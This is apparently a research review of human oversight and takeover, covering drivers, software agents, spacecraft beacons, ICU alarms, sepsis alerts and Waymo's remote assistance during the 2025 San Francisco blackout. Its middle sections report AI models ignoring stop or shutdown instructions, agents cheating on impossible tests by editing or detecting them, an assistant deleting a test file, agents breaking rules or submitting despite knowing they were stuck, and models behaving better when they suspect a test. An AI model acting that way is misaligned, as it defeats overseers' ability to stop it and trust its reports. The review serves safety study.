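Drivers holding a device take longer to retake control because they have to put it down first. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which moving the arms back to the controls took longer than perceiving and processing the request to take over. Traffic also adds time because the driver has to look around before choosing a manoeuvre.

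The effect of surprise suggests that drivers would take back control more slowly on real roads than in these experiments. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, and the second takeover was one second faster than the first. A driver on a real motorway may go months before getting a first request. Nearly all the studies also used simulators, where a slow response can't hurt anyone.

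Drivers do not always take over more slowly in real cars, however. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles, including an analysis of 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, and calculates an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from that analysis's data. Those drivers were presumably testing the cars and watching the road, so the average is a poor guide to how quickly someone reading a book would take over.

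### Why the slowest drivers matter

Takeover times are right-skewed, with most fairly short but a few very long. The average takeover time can therefore be reassuring even when the system isn't safe, because a crash depends on whether one particular driver responds in time.

In an invented example, two warning designs each give drivers seven seconds to take back control. Drivers take an average of 3.5 seconds with the first design, with a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds, and an average of 3 seconds with the second, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, a common right-skewed curve, about 120 drivers in 10,000 takeovers would be too late with the first design and about 450 with the second, even though the second is faster on average.

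In the studies, conditions with longer average times usually had a wider spread too, so the average provides some information about slow drivers. But Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their results cannot show what time limit is safe. The averages are also too low because they exclude drivers who never responded. A time limit based on these averages would not account for the people who most need the car to stop by itself.

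### Hands on the wheel

Some studies measure takeover time as the time until the driver's hands return to the wheel. Liang and colleagues reject this measure because it may record little more than a reflex. They cite two studies in which the time to get physically ready hardly varied between traffic situations, although some are clearly harder to understand than others. They prefer to measure the time until the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers usually define as turning the steering wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

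Drivers may make the wrong input even when they act deliberately. Zhang and colleagues mention experiments in which drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Liang and colleagues cite a study in which drivers given seven seconds to take over had low situation awareness, even though experiments commonly allow seven seconds and the average takeover time is well below that.

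Drivers therefore need time after they first touch the controls. Liang and colleagues call this extra time the takeover buffer:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

Across ten studies that recommended a time budget, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6 seconds. On those figures, drivers need more than twice as long to complete the takeover safely as they do to start it. The total of 8.65 seconds is a little below the ten-second minimum in UN Regulation 157.

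The buffer is a rough estimate, partly because researchers tested only a few time budgets. In eight of the 11 studies that Liang and colleagues list, the researchers recommended a budget at least as long as the longest one they had tested. Comparing four seconds with seven can't show whether nine would be better.

Drivers may mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm, so more time is not always better. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long each driver will need and add a buffer. The car must make this prediction accurately before the emergency begins. They consider sensors in the steering wheel and pedals well tested for this purpose, but cameras that track attention and heart rate monitors less proven.

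When the engineer acknowledges the page, she is like a driver putting her hands on the wheel. Her acknowledgment shows that she is there, but not that she knows which drawings are disappearing. Her recorded response time will look excellent even if she stops the wrong agent after thirty seconds.

### Can people catch a software agent's mistakes?

A driver who looks up can see an obstacle on the road, but when a software agent wrongly deletes a drawing, the log entry may look like any other. Research on operators of software agents is much newer than the driving studies. It deals mostly with whether people notice a mistake, and less with whether they can stop the agent in time.

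*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) is a study of how software developers supervise their agents. The developers set limits in advance, plan the work with the agent, watch the agent as it works and review the result. They also use shortcuts, such as treating code that passes its tests as correct, which catches only the mistakes the tests cover.

Plan review has a similar weakness. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. The file agent's plan might be to find duplicate drawings and delete the older copies, which is what the firm wants. A plan written before the agent opened the renamed folder could not have revealed the agent's mistake.

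Requiring approval for each step would let the engineer catch this mistake if she checked every file. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who receive a stream of approval requests stop paying close attention, which they call approval fatigue. They suggest requiring approval only before consequential steps, or letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and show all its changes together. Batch review gives the engineer more context, but the deletions have to remain reversible until she finishes the review. Records of approvals in everyday use are better evidence about fatigue than this argument.

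People can miss an agent's errors even when they have a live view of its activity. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants who saw a long display of the agent's steps and summaries missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. The researchers then built an interface that stated what the task required and what the agent had assumed. With this interface, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully.

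The time saved is useful because understanding the problem was one of the longest steps in the engineer's response. The extra confidence is more worrying, because an operator who is surer of her judgement but no more accurate may be less likely to check again or wake a colleague. The participants were also checking answers to questions, so they did not have to act before an agent did more damage.

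People may not notice when they stop checking an AI's work. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) began with a preliminary study of 12 people, who could describe times when they had supervised an AI less carefully but did not necessarily recognise the lapse as it happened. The main study tracked the gaze and bodily responses of 36 people as they worked with a coding agent, whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong with no outward sign. Mistakes of the last kind are the most like the deleted drawings, because somebody has to look for them.

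Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output to measure whether its supervisors catch them. Bainbridge had warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate, because the operator would stop trusting it. The two positions are compatible if the firm tells its staff about the tests and reveals each planted error afterwards. The errors could appear in a review screen without changing real files. Frequent tests would still overstate people's vigilance, because real failures are rarer and people are more likely to miss rare errors.

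Mitchell and colleagues claim more broadly that supervising agents erodes the abilities it requires. They apply Bainbridge's argument to agents and cite studies of declining skill and critical thinking among AI users. They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to judge, they write, whereas an agent takes actions that its user has to authorise. The distinction is fair, but this is a position paper, not an experiment. A study would have to follow the same operators for months to show how much of their ability to catch errors they lose.

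### What the controls need

The controls for correcting an agent have had even less testing. Herrmann lists requirements for an intervention interface, the displays and controls a person uses to temporarily change what an automated system does. He bases them on general principles of interface design and says that no empirical study has derived such requirements. He also thinks interventions are hard to study in a laboratory because they respond to exceptional problems that researchers can't reproduce systematically. The driving studies suggest that he is too pessimistic, since researchers have staged such problems in simulators for years.

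**Feedback.** Herrmann wants the interface to give informative feedback and show who is in control before, during and after an intervention. Bainbridge's plant operator illustrates the need for this, since someone who can't tell a fault from the effect of his own last action may correct the wrong thing. The engineer needs to know whether the server received her command, whether the agent has stopped and whether files are still disappearing. She can't learn any of this from a "stop sent" message. The requirement is well supported in principle, but the driving and agent studies do not show how much time such feedback saves.

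The out-of-the-loop research is the strongest evidence that an interface should not require operators to remember earlier states. An operator who was asleep has nothing to remember, so the interface has to show what changed and when. But the agent studies suggest that a complete history is not enough, since people missed important errors in a detailed one. A list of current drawings deleted since 2:00 a.m. would help the operator more than a record of every command.

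Herrmann ranks interventions by the mental effort they take. A pause is the easiest, because the person only has to decide when to resume. Taking over the work requires more effort, and changing the system's rules requires even more, because the person has to predict the effects. He derived this ranking from a theory of how people plan actions and did not test it.

The driving research doesn't establish whether having to choose slows people down. Across studies, takeovers that required drivers to choose between braking and steering were slightly faster than the simplest ones, but Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because those takeovers were also more urgent. Bainbridge's advice to buy time with a well-practised response is a sensible compromise. The first screen could show one large pause button, and the other choices once the agent has stopped. This works only for systems that can pause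 safely.

Herrmann wants interventions to end by themselves, so that nobody forgets to turn the system back on. He gives the example of truck drivers who switch off their emergency braking assistant when cars cut in from a slip road, then sometimes forget to restore it. A button that suspended the assistant for a short time would solve that problem. The same feature would be dangerous on the file agent, which might start deleting again while the engineer was still reading. The braking assistant protects people while it is on, but the agent does harm only while it is running, so a timer should return a system to whichever state is safer.

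Herrmann also asks for a way to undo an intervention. The engineer might pause the wrong agent, and she will act sooner if she knows she can reverse a mistake. He notes that people avoid emergency stops when restarting is slow and expensive.

### Requested and enforced stops

One button may send the agent a request to stop, while another with the same label prevents it from acting.

A requested stop is a message that the software adds to the text the AI model is working from. The model has to interpret it and choose not to issue another command. This can fail by accident, because the model may not see the message until a long command finishes, or may take "stop deleting those" to mean only one folder. Some models have also failed to comply with clear instructions to stop or shut down. The advantage of a request is that an agent that complies can leave its work in order.

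An enforced stop, such as cancelling the agent's password, works outside the model. An ordinary program can also block the agent's commands or end the process the agent runs in. These methods work only if the agent can't change the program that enforces the stop, so the program needs its own password and settings that the agent can't edit.

The stop also has to take effect on the system that carries out the agent's commands. In the Friday incident, ending the agent's process would have prevented new commands but left its queued deletions running. The server had to reject those deletions, along with any from other agents or scheduled jobs that the first agent had started.

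The two kinds of stop need different proof that they worked. An agent's message that it has stopped is weak evidence because it comes from the system that has gone wrong. The server's record of deletions is better evidence, and the interface should display it after either kind.

A designer can combine the two by sending a request and enforcing the stop if the agent does not finish within a set time. This resembles the robot arm's controlled stop. The right delay depends on how fast the agent can do harm. A ten-second delay would do little harm if the agent were deleting one file a minute, but the agent in the 103-second case would have deleted about 4,700 more files in that time. For an agent that fast, the button should block deletions at once and then ask the agent to tidy up.

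## Experiments on AI systems that call for a human

An operator can press a stop button only after something draws her attention to the agent. So far that has mostly been a monitor, but the agent may be the first to detect that it is stuck or unsure. Engineers built machines that call for help long before language models existed, and some of the clearest lessons come from a spacecraft.

### Four tones from Deep Space 1

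NASA launched Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to try out new technologies. Controllers usually contacted a distant spacecraft several times a week or even daily, and engineers spent much of their time on data that showed nothing wrong, according to Sherwood, Wyatt and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned During Implementation and Early Operations*. In the beacon trial, software on board assessed the spacecraft's condition and reduced it to one of four radio tones:

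| Tone | What the ground should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Nothing | All functions working |
| Interesting | Make contact when convenient | A device has reset itself |
| Important | Make contact within a certain time | Memory nearly full |
| Urgent | Make contact immediately | A critical part has failed and the spacecraft cannot recover alone |

Because a tone is so simple, receiving it takes a smaller antenna than receiving detailed data. The plan was to notify staff of routine events by email, of significant ones by pager, and of emergencies perhaps by an automated voice call. Staff would have to acknowledge every notification. If the tone indicated that contact was needed, controllers would book a large antenna and download a summary of what had happened.

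The nominal tone served the same purpose as a monitor's regular message that it is working. If no tone arrived at the scheduled time, ground operators had a reason to investigate. In *Beacon Monitor Operations Experiment*, DeCoste, Finley and colleagues describe a proposed space telescope that would lack this safeguard because it would transmit a beacon only when it had a problem.

The radio link worked in three tests in April 1999. Each time, the onboard software selected the "interesting" tone, and the engineer on the ground identified it without knowing which tone to expect.

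Deciding when to call was harder. The team set alarm limits just outside the range of readings since launch, but several sensors crossed them within hours because many of the limits were in different units from the data. Later, temperatures drifted down as the spacecraft moved away from the sun. Power and temperature readings left their normal ranges, as engineers expected, when the spacecraft turned to take pictures for navigation, so the team applied separate limits during such manoeuvres. A program that learned its limits from past data did little better. It monitored ten temperature sensors and raised three alarms, two of them false and one unexplained.

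Controllers did not rely on the beacon during the main mission, and they never enabled the software that would have sent the urgent tone when the spacecraft put itself into standby. The trial therefore showed that a spacecraft can send a simple call for help, but it did not show whether the spacecraft would send one in a real emergency.

According to SpaceNews, New Horizons, which flew past Pluto in 2015, was the first mission to use such a beacon operationally. It sent a weekly tone while it hibernated. In *No Sleeping Back on Earth!*, Stern (2017) reports only a handful of "red" tones in about 250 weeks on the way to Pluto. NASA (2026) reported that every tone was "green" during a 321-day hibernation that ended in June 2026. By then a signal took almost nine hours to reach Earth, and a fault that began just after one tone could have gone unreported for a week. Such a delay is tolerable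 for a spacecraft with most of its systems switched off, but not for an AI agent that is deleting files.

### When a call is worth making

An agent should call a person when

expected loss of acting alone > cost of the call + expected loss after the person's answer

Suppose the file agent is about to delete a folder that might contain current drawings. Deleting it wrongly would cost the firm $2,000. Asking the engineer takes $30 of her time, and a 1% chance of a wrong deletion remains after she answers, which adds an expected loss of $20. Asking therefore has an expected cost of $50, so the agent should ask if its chance of being wrong is above 2.5%, the point at which acting alone also has an expected cost of $50. It should ask at a 10% chance of error, where acting alone has an expected loss of $200, and carry on at 1%, where the expected loss is $20.

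If waking the engineer at night costs $200 instead of $30, the cutoff rises to 11%, so a 10% chance of error no longer justifies a call. The agent still should not delete the folder, because it can skip it and ask in the morning for $30, which is cheaper than either calling at night or risking the deletion.

The rule works only if the agent's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it is wrong about roughly 10% of the folders to which it gives a 10% chance of error. An overconfident agent that puts the chance at 1% when it is really 10% will delete the folder, expecting an average loss of $20 when the actual average is $200.

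Calibration is not enough, though. Suppose 10 of 100 folders contain current drawings. An agent that gives every folder a 10% chance of error is perfectly calibrated, but it asks about all 100 and uses $3,000 of the engineer's time. An agent that can identify those ten asks only about them and uses $300.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) adapts this rule for a small AI model that can hand a task to a stronger one. The small model repeatedly updates its estimate of whether it will succeed, based on signs of uncertainty in its own output. Because it can also work a little longer and hand over later, the best threshold differs from the one given by a simple comparison. The paper proves that the method's losses depend on how well these signals are calibrated, and in simulations the method fails as expected when calibration is poor. It leaves open whether the signals from current language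 models are calibrated well enough. Unlike a human operator, the helper is another model that is always available and costs the same at any hour.

### Missed questions and needless ones

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents ask for information they cannot find or work out. They removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each of 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. In one task, the agent had to count "quick pit stops" without being told what counted as quick. The agent could question a simulated human, a language model that supplied a missing fact only if the agent asked about that fact specifically.

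The benchmark measures both missed requests, where the agent never successfully asked about a gap, and needless ones, where it asked a question that matched none of the gaps.

| Model | Requests missed, databases | Questions needless, databases | Requests missed, software | Questions needless, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 45% | 77% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 46% | 73% | 48% |
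| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 64% | 64% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 46% | 65% | 74% |

When given all the facts, the models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts, but only 5% to 39% when they had to ask for missing facts. On the software tasks, the range fell from 67–85% to 1–9%.

Part of that sharp drop comes from the scoring, because an agent had to fill every gap to pass. If an agent asks successfully about each of four independent gaps 61% of the time, it will fill all four in only about 14% of attempts. The reported share of needless questions may also be too high, because a sensible question about something the researchers had not removed counts against the agent, but the scoring does less to explain the missed requests.

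The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised trouble more often, but in 45% of what Trinh and colleagues classed as its alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway, so better detection of doubt would not fix those failures.

Asking all the questions at the start does not work either, because most gaps become visible only during the work. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the data, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

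Training can improve a model's judgement about when to ask for help. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. On those numbers alone, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of being useful, so the reward takes the person's attention into account. The trained model skipped fewer necessary questions and asked fewer needless ones, and training on database tasks also helped on software tasks. A firm that pages people at night would presumably want a higher penalty.

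An agent may need to call a human for reasons other than missing facts. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) has 516 tasks in which the instructions are incomplete, the task is impossible, or the agent needs approval, sometimes in combination. The best system succeeded in 48.6% of them, but this score covers the whole task, so it includes failures unrelated to asking. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of longer tasks, also measures how much each question improves the result, which is closer to what the deferral rule requires.

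### Unclear rules prompt few questions

An agent can usually tell that it lacks a filename because it cannot continue without one, but it may be able to continue without a rule about what it must not touch. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated these cases by rewriting 48 tasks so that the goal, the context or the rules were either ambiguous or missing. It tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its instructions and tools), for a total of 20,160 runs.

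Nobody answered the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. They replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the fully specified task.

| Missing from the instructions | Task finished | Rules obeyed | Both | Estimated gain in "both" if somebody had answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | n/a |
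| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 24.1 points |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 9.6 points |
| Rules | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0% | 3.2 points |

Agents without the rules finished as many tasks as fully informed ones, but broke a rule in every task they finished. These agents had no hint of the rules, so they could not be expected to follow them. But when the rules were present and ambiguous, agents still finished 72% of the tasks and obeyed the rules in only 47% of runs. They seldom asked questions, so answering them would have raised the share of runs that both finished and complied by just three percentage points. That estimate is high, because it assumes that a single question would have recovered all the missing information.

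This pattern is worrying for emergency communication because an agent most needs to call a human when it could easily finish its task by doing something forbidden. An agent that cannot finish its task does little damage while it waits for an answer.

The harness, the software around the model, affected how often agents asked questions more than the model did. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked a question in 27% of the underspecified runs, compared with 9% to 11% in the other three harnesses. A company can therefore change how often its agents call for a human without changing the model, and may do so by accident when it updates the harness.

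### Giving the agent a way out

In the benchmarks above, the agent lacked information. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) instead gave agents two conflicting demands. They altered the automatic tests in standard programming tasks so that no program could satisfy both the tests and the written specification. The instructions gave the specification priority, so any agent that passed the tests had cheated, for example by editing them or writing code that recognised them.

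In the version with openly contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of the larger software tasks and OpenAI's o3 in 49%. Zhong and colleagues then told the models that if they found an error in the task, they could submit a phrase that flagged it for human intervention and ended the run. GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9% and o3's to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

The original instructions had already told the models to stop and explain if the tests were flawed, but without the flag the models could not end the task early and had to keep working through a fixed number of turns. Adding the flag slightly lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks.

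No person ever replied to the flag, and raising it ended the run, which removed any later opportunity to cheat. The experiment therefore shows the effect of giving models a way to end the run, but not that they behaved better because they had someone to call. It also doesn't show what an agent would do if it had to wait an hour for an answer, or if the answer was to carry on.

### Are staged tests any guide?

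All of these tests are staged. Every task in *ImpossibleBench* is impossible, unlike nearly all tasks in ordinary work, so an agent that readily flags contradictions in the test might also flag many harmless oddities at work. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Mentioning a flag in the instructions hints that the examiners expect the model to use it, and the model might respond to this hint only in the runs that offer a flag, which would exaggerate the flag's effect.

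Only staged experiments can show for certain when an agent should have called for a human. Records from deployed coding agents and robotaxis can show how often they ask for help, but seldom when they needed help and didn't ask. The behaviour also occurs outside the laboratory. Zhong and colleagues cite a developer whose assistant dealt with failing tests by deleting the test file. As with the alarm experiments, the comparison between two designs is more trustworthy than the rate for either one. On this evidence, it is reasonable to give an agent a clear way to call for a human, but not to expect the agent to use it nine times out of ten.

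### When the agent sees nothing to report

A better way to call a human does not help an agent that has misjudged its situation. If the file agent estimates a 0.1% chance that it is deleting current drawings, its expected loss from acting alone is $2, well below the $20 it expects to lose even after asking, so it would not call even if calls were free.

Deep Space 1 had a fault of this kind. Part of its flight software stored sensor readings between 128 and 255 as negative numbers. For any sensor whose normal range crossed 128, no alarm limits could work, and the beacon software could have reported that all was well while the reading was dangerously high. Engineers found the fault by looking at the readings themselves and seeing negative values that those sensors could not produce. The regular nominal tone would not have revealed the fault, because it shows only that the software is running,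 not that its assessment is correct.

The second channel is worth having even if it is imperfect. Zhong and colleagues found that AI monitors caught 42% to 65% of the cheating on the larger software tasks. If they caught the same share of the 9% of runs in which GPT-5 cheated despite having the flag, only 3% to 5% of runs would contain undetected cheating. The share caught could be lower, since the cheating that remains may be harder to spot and an AI monitor may share the agent's blind spots. The engineering firm's count of deletions is much cruder, but it would page the engineer regardless of how the agent had classified the folder.

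## Records from hospitals and robotaxi fleets

Hospitals and robotaxi companies keep records of alarms and calls for help during everyday work, including some days when things went very wrong. In intensive care, a monitor sounds an alarm about a patient, while a driverless taxi sends a request for help with its own problem.

### A month of alarms in intensive care

In March 2013, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, counted 2,558,760 alarms from 77 beds in 31 days. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which they give as 187 per bed per day. (Divided among all 77 beds, the total comes to 160, so they presumably counted only occupied beds.)

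At that rate, one bed produces an audible alarm about every eight minutes. Process plants aim for one alarm every ten minutes per operator, and an intensive care nurse often cares for several patients.

Four nurses with doctorates then checked 12,671 alarms for irregular heart rhythms against the rest of each patient's recording. For example, an alarm for a stopped heart was false if the patient's blood pressure was still pulsing. The nurses judged 88.8% of the alarms false. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat, so about 12 might have needed treatment.

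Some false alarms had physical causes, such as toothbrushing, which can produce a signal that resembles a lethal rhythm. Others came from the software, which could misread a weak signal from one electrode even when another had a clear one. The hospital's settings also contributed. The manufacturer's default for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, was a silent message, but the hospital had changed it to a beep, so patients who had the condition all the time kept setting it off. Drew and colleagues recommend an alarm only when atrial fibrillation starts or stops.

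These figures are more than a decade old and come from one hospital with one make of monitor, but they are not unusual. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites studies in which 86% to 99.5% of monitor alarms were false.

### Does the load cause the fatigue?

Drew and colleagues describe a patient's death at another hospital, which the press reported in 2010. The monitor sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

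The effect is harder to measure across many nurses, and the San Francisco study did not time their responses. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue or established how strongly it depends on the number of alarms. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a 2024 survey of 70 nurses at a German hospital, found that those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more alarm fatigue than those who worked fewer. This is weak evidence against an effect, because the survey was small and even the part-time nurses heard many alarms.

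*Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions to Reduce Alarm Frequency* (Paine et al., 2016) found two studies in which nurses exposed to more alarms took longer to respond. This is consistent with the cry-wolf experiments, although nurses with many alarms may also respond slowly because they are busy.

Hospitals can cut the number of alarms sharply. *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen et al., 2014) reported an 89% fall in audible alarms on one ward at Boston Medical Center after staff changed the default settings, without new equipment. Paine and colleagues considered wider alarm limits, short delays before an alarm sounds and fresh electrodes promising but unproven. Fewer alarms are an improvement only if staff still catch the emergencies, and an alarm count can't show that because it leaves out dangerous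 rhythms that didn't trigger an alarm.

### Alerts that predict sepsis

Researchers have to start with the patients instead of the alarms to count the emergencies that a system missed. Wong and colleagues (2021) did this in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, which tested a model from Epic, a large supplier of medical-record software. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves the chance of survival.

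Researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, its sepsis prediction model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and 12% of those alerts were correct. The model caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, or two-thirds. Doctors had failed to give antibiotics promptly in only 183 of the cases it caught, so there was one potentially useful alert for every 38 patients flagged.

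Accounting for timing makes the model look even weaker. Sepsis is easy to predict once a doctor has ordered tests and treatment for it, because those orders are in the record. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) counted only predictions made before doctors had recognised the illness, and found that Epic's model did no better than chance. Epic has since revised the model, so neither result describes the current version.

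A study of another system, TREWS, seems to show the opposite. *Prospective, Multi-Site Study of Patient Outcomes after Implementation of the TREWS Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System for Sepsis* (Adams et al., 2022) analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the patient's risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjustment for differences between patients.

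This does not show that the alert saved them, because nobody randomly assigned patients to fast or slow confirmation. Clinicians confirmed some alerts sooner for reasons that could also affect survival. A crowded ward may be slow to confirm an alert and slow with everything else. Clinicians may also take longer to confirm an alert when a patient's symptoms are puzzling, and such patients may do worse anyway. The researchers could adjust for what the medical record contained, but not for how busy the ward was or how uncertain the doctor felt. They also did not compare these patients with patients at hospitals without the alert.

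The two studies also test different stages. Wong and colleagues measured whether alerts were correct, while Adams and colleagues measured what happened after people acted on correct alerts. A system could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

The best evidence that a sepsis alert can save lives comes from a randomised trial of a simple alert that used a short checklist of vital signs instead of machine learning. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi et al., 2025) randomised the order in which 45 wards at five Saudi hospitals switched on the alert. Among about 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert, after adjustment. This result depended partly on the nurses and doctors who responded, so the same alert could help less at another hospital.

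### How a robotaxi asks for help

Remote assistance means that a person at a distance responds to queries from a vehicle without driving it. Much of the public information about it comes from letters that companies sent to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026.

Waymo was the largest of the robotaxi companies contacted, and its letter describes how a car gets help from a human agent. When the car meets something ambiguous, such as a blocked lane, it sends a question. Software assigns the question to a free agent with the right training, who looks at the scene and replies with a fact or a suggested path. The car compares the suggestion with what its sensors now show, and can follow it, wait or reject it. In one example, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the exchange ends, the agent takes the next question, probably from a different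 car.

The car keeps control throughout and, according to Waymo, usually resolves the question before the agent answers. The agents do not watch cars between questions, so they do not help when a car misjudges a situation without asking a question.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. About half of the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. A more senior team in the United States handles collisions and calls from the police. Other companies have different arrangements:

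| Company | Where the agents are | Can they drive the vehicle? | One-way signal delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | No, apart from a 2 mph tool so far used only in training | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | United States | No | 333 at worst |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140, 500 at worst |
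| Aurora (trucks) | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | Not disclosed |

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, examines signal delays closely and argues that Waymo's use of overseas agents adds risk. These delays are fractions of a second, while Waymo says a complete answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, so most of the time goes to finding an agent and waiting for that person to think. Waymo did not give its slowest times, which matter most in an emergency. All seven companies the senator wrote to refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help.

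The letters also describe different plans for when nobody is free to answer. Aurora (2026) requires its trucks to stay safe without an answer, for example by pulling off the freeway. According to its letter, Zoox monitors how busy its agents are and takes robotaxis out of service if necessary, which reduces the number of questions before the queue grows too long.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo cars are supposed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. They can do this without help, but they sometimes asked a human agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new.

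The car waited at the junction until an agent replied, so its default after a timeout was to stay put. That is reasonable for one car that needs help on a quiet street, but hundreds of cars were driving through the same blackout that afternoon.

The following times come from two filings with the state regulator, one by Waymo (2026) and the other SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city's transport agency wrote with its emergency services:

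| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights go dark. |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic. |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power. |
| 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation climb well above normal, and answers slow down. |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out. A stopped Waymo car blocks it, and it arrives 40 minutes late. |
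| 5:32 p.m. | The city tells driverless-car companies to avoid a fire near Grant Avenue. A Waymo car blocks one of the fire crews. |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher trying to get that car moved is still on hold with Waymo. |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its rides. |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of stopped cars. |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, totaling more than 53 hours. One car could be counted several times, although some press and official accounts reported the figure as more than 1,500 stalled cars. The total also includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic.

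More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. A Waymo spokesman told KQED (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026) that the company's own crews or tow trucks collected 62 cars and emergency workers moved two, but the city's records list at least four moved by emergency workers.

The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights successfully, though that did not help the patient waiting for the ambulance. Even if all 1,593 long stops had happened at dark lights, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no such stop.

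Dispatchers who needed Waymo to move its cars also had to wait. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., they made 31 calls to the company's hotline for emergency services. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. According to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, Waymo blamed the slow answers on the same surge in requests from its cars.

There had been a warning during an emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline and got no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo.

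### Was it the queue that theory predicts?

The Waymo outage broadly fits this pattern. Erlang C assumes that requests are independent, but these had a common cause. Waymo had enough agents for normal days and smaller outages, but during this one requests arrived faster than the agents could answer them. The city's reports peaked after Waymo suspended its rides, which fits the prediction that a backlog outlasts the surge that caused it. However, the peak may also have come late because reports can lag behind events and suspending rides did not instantly take the cars off the streets.

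Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so somebody might have to free one car before the next could move. An agent who answers one car's question at a time could easily miss that. Daw and colleagues had described this kind of chain reaction in 2019.

The published averages don't explain the backlog, however. If every one of the 7,000 crossings had prompted a question, that would have been about 11 a minute between noon and 11 p.m. Seventy agents who took 30 seconds per answer could handle 140 a minute. (The 30 seconds is an assumption, and the 70 agents are the figure for two months later.)

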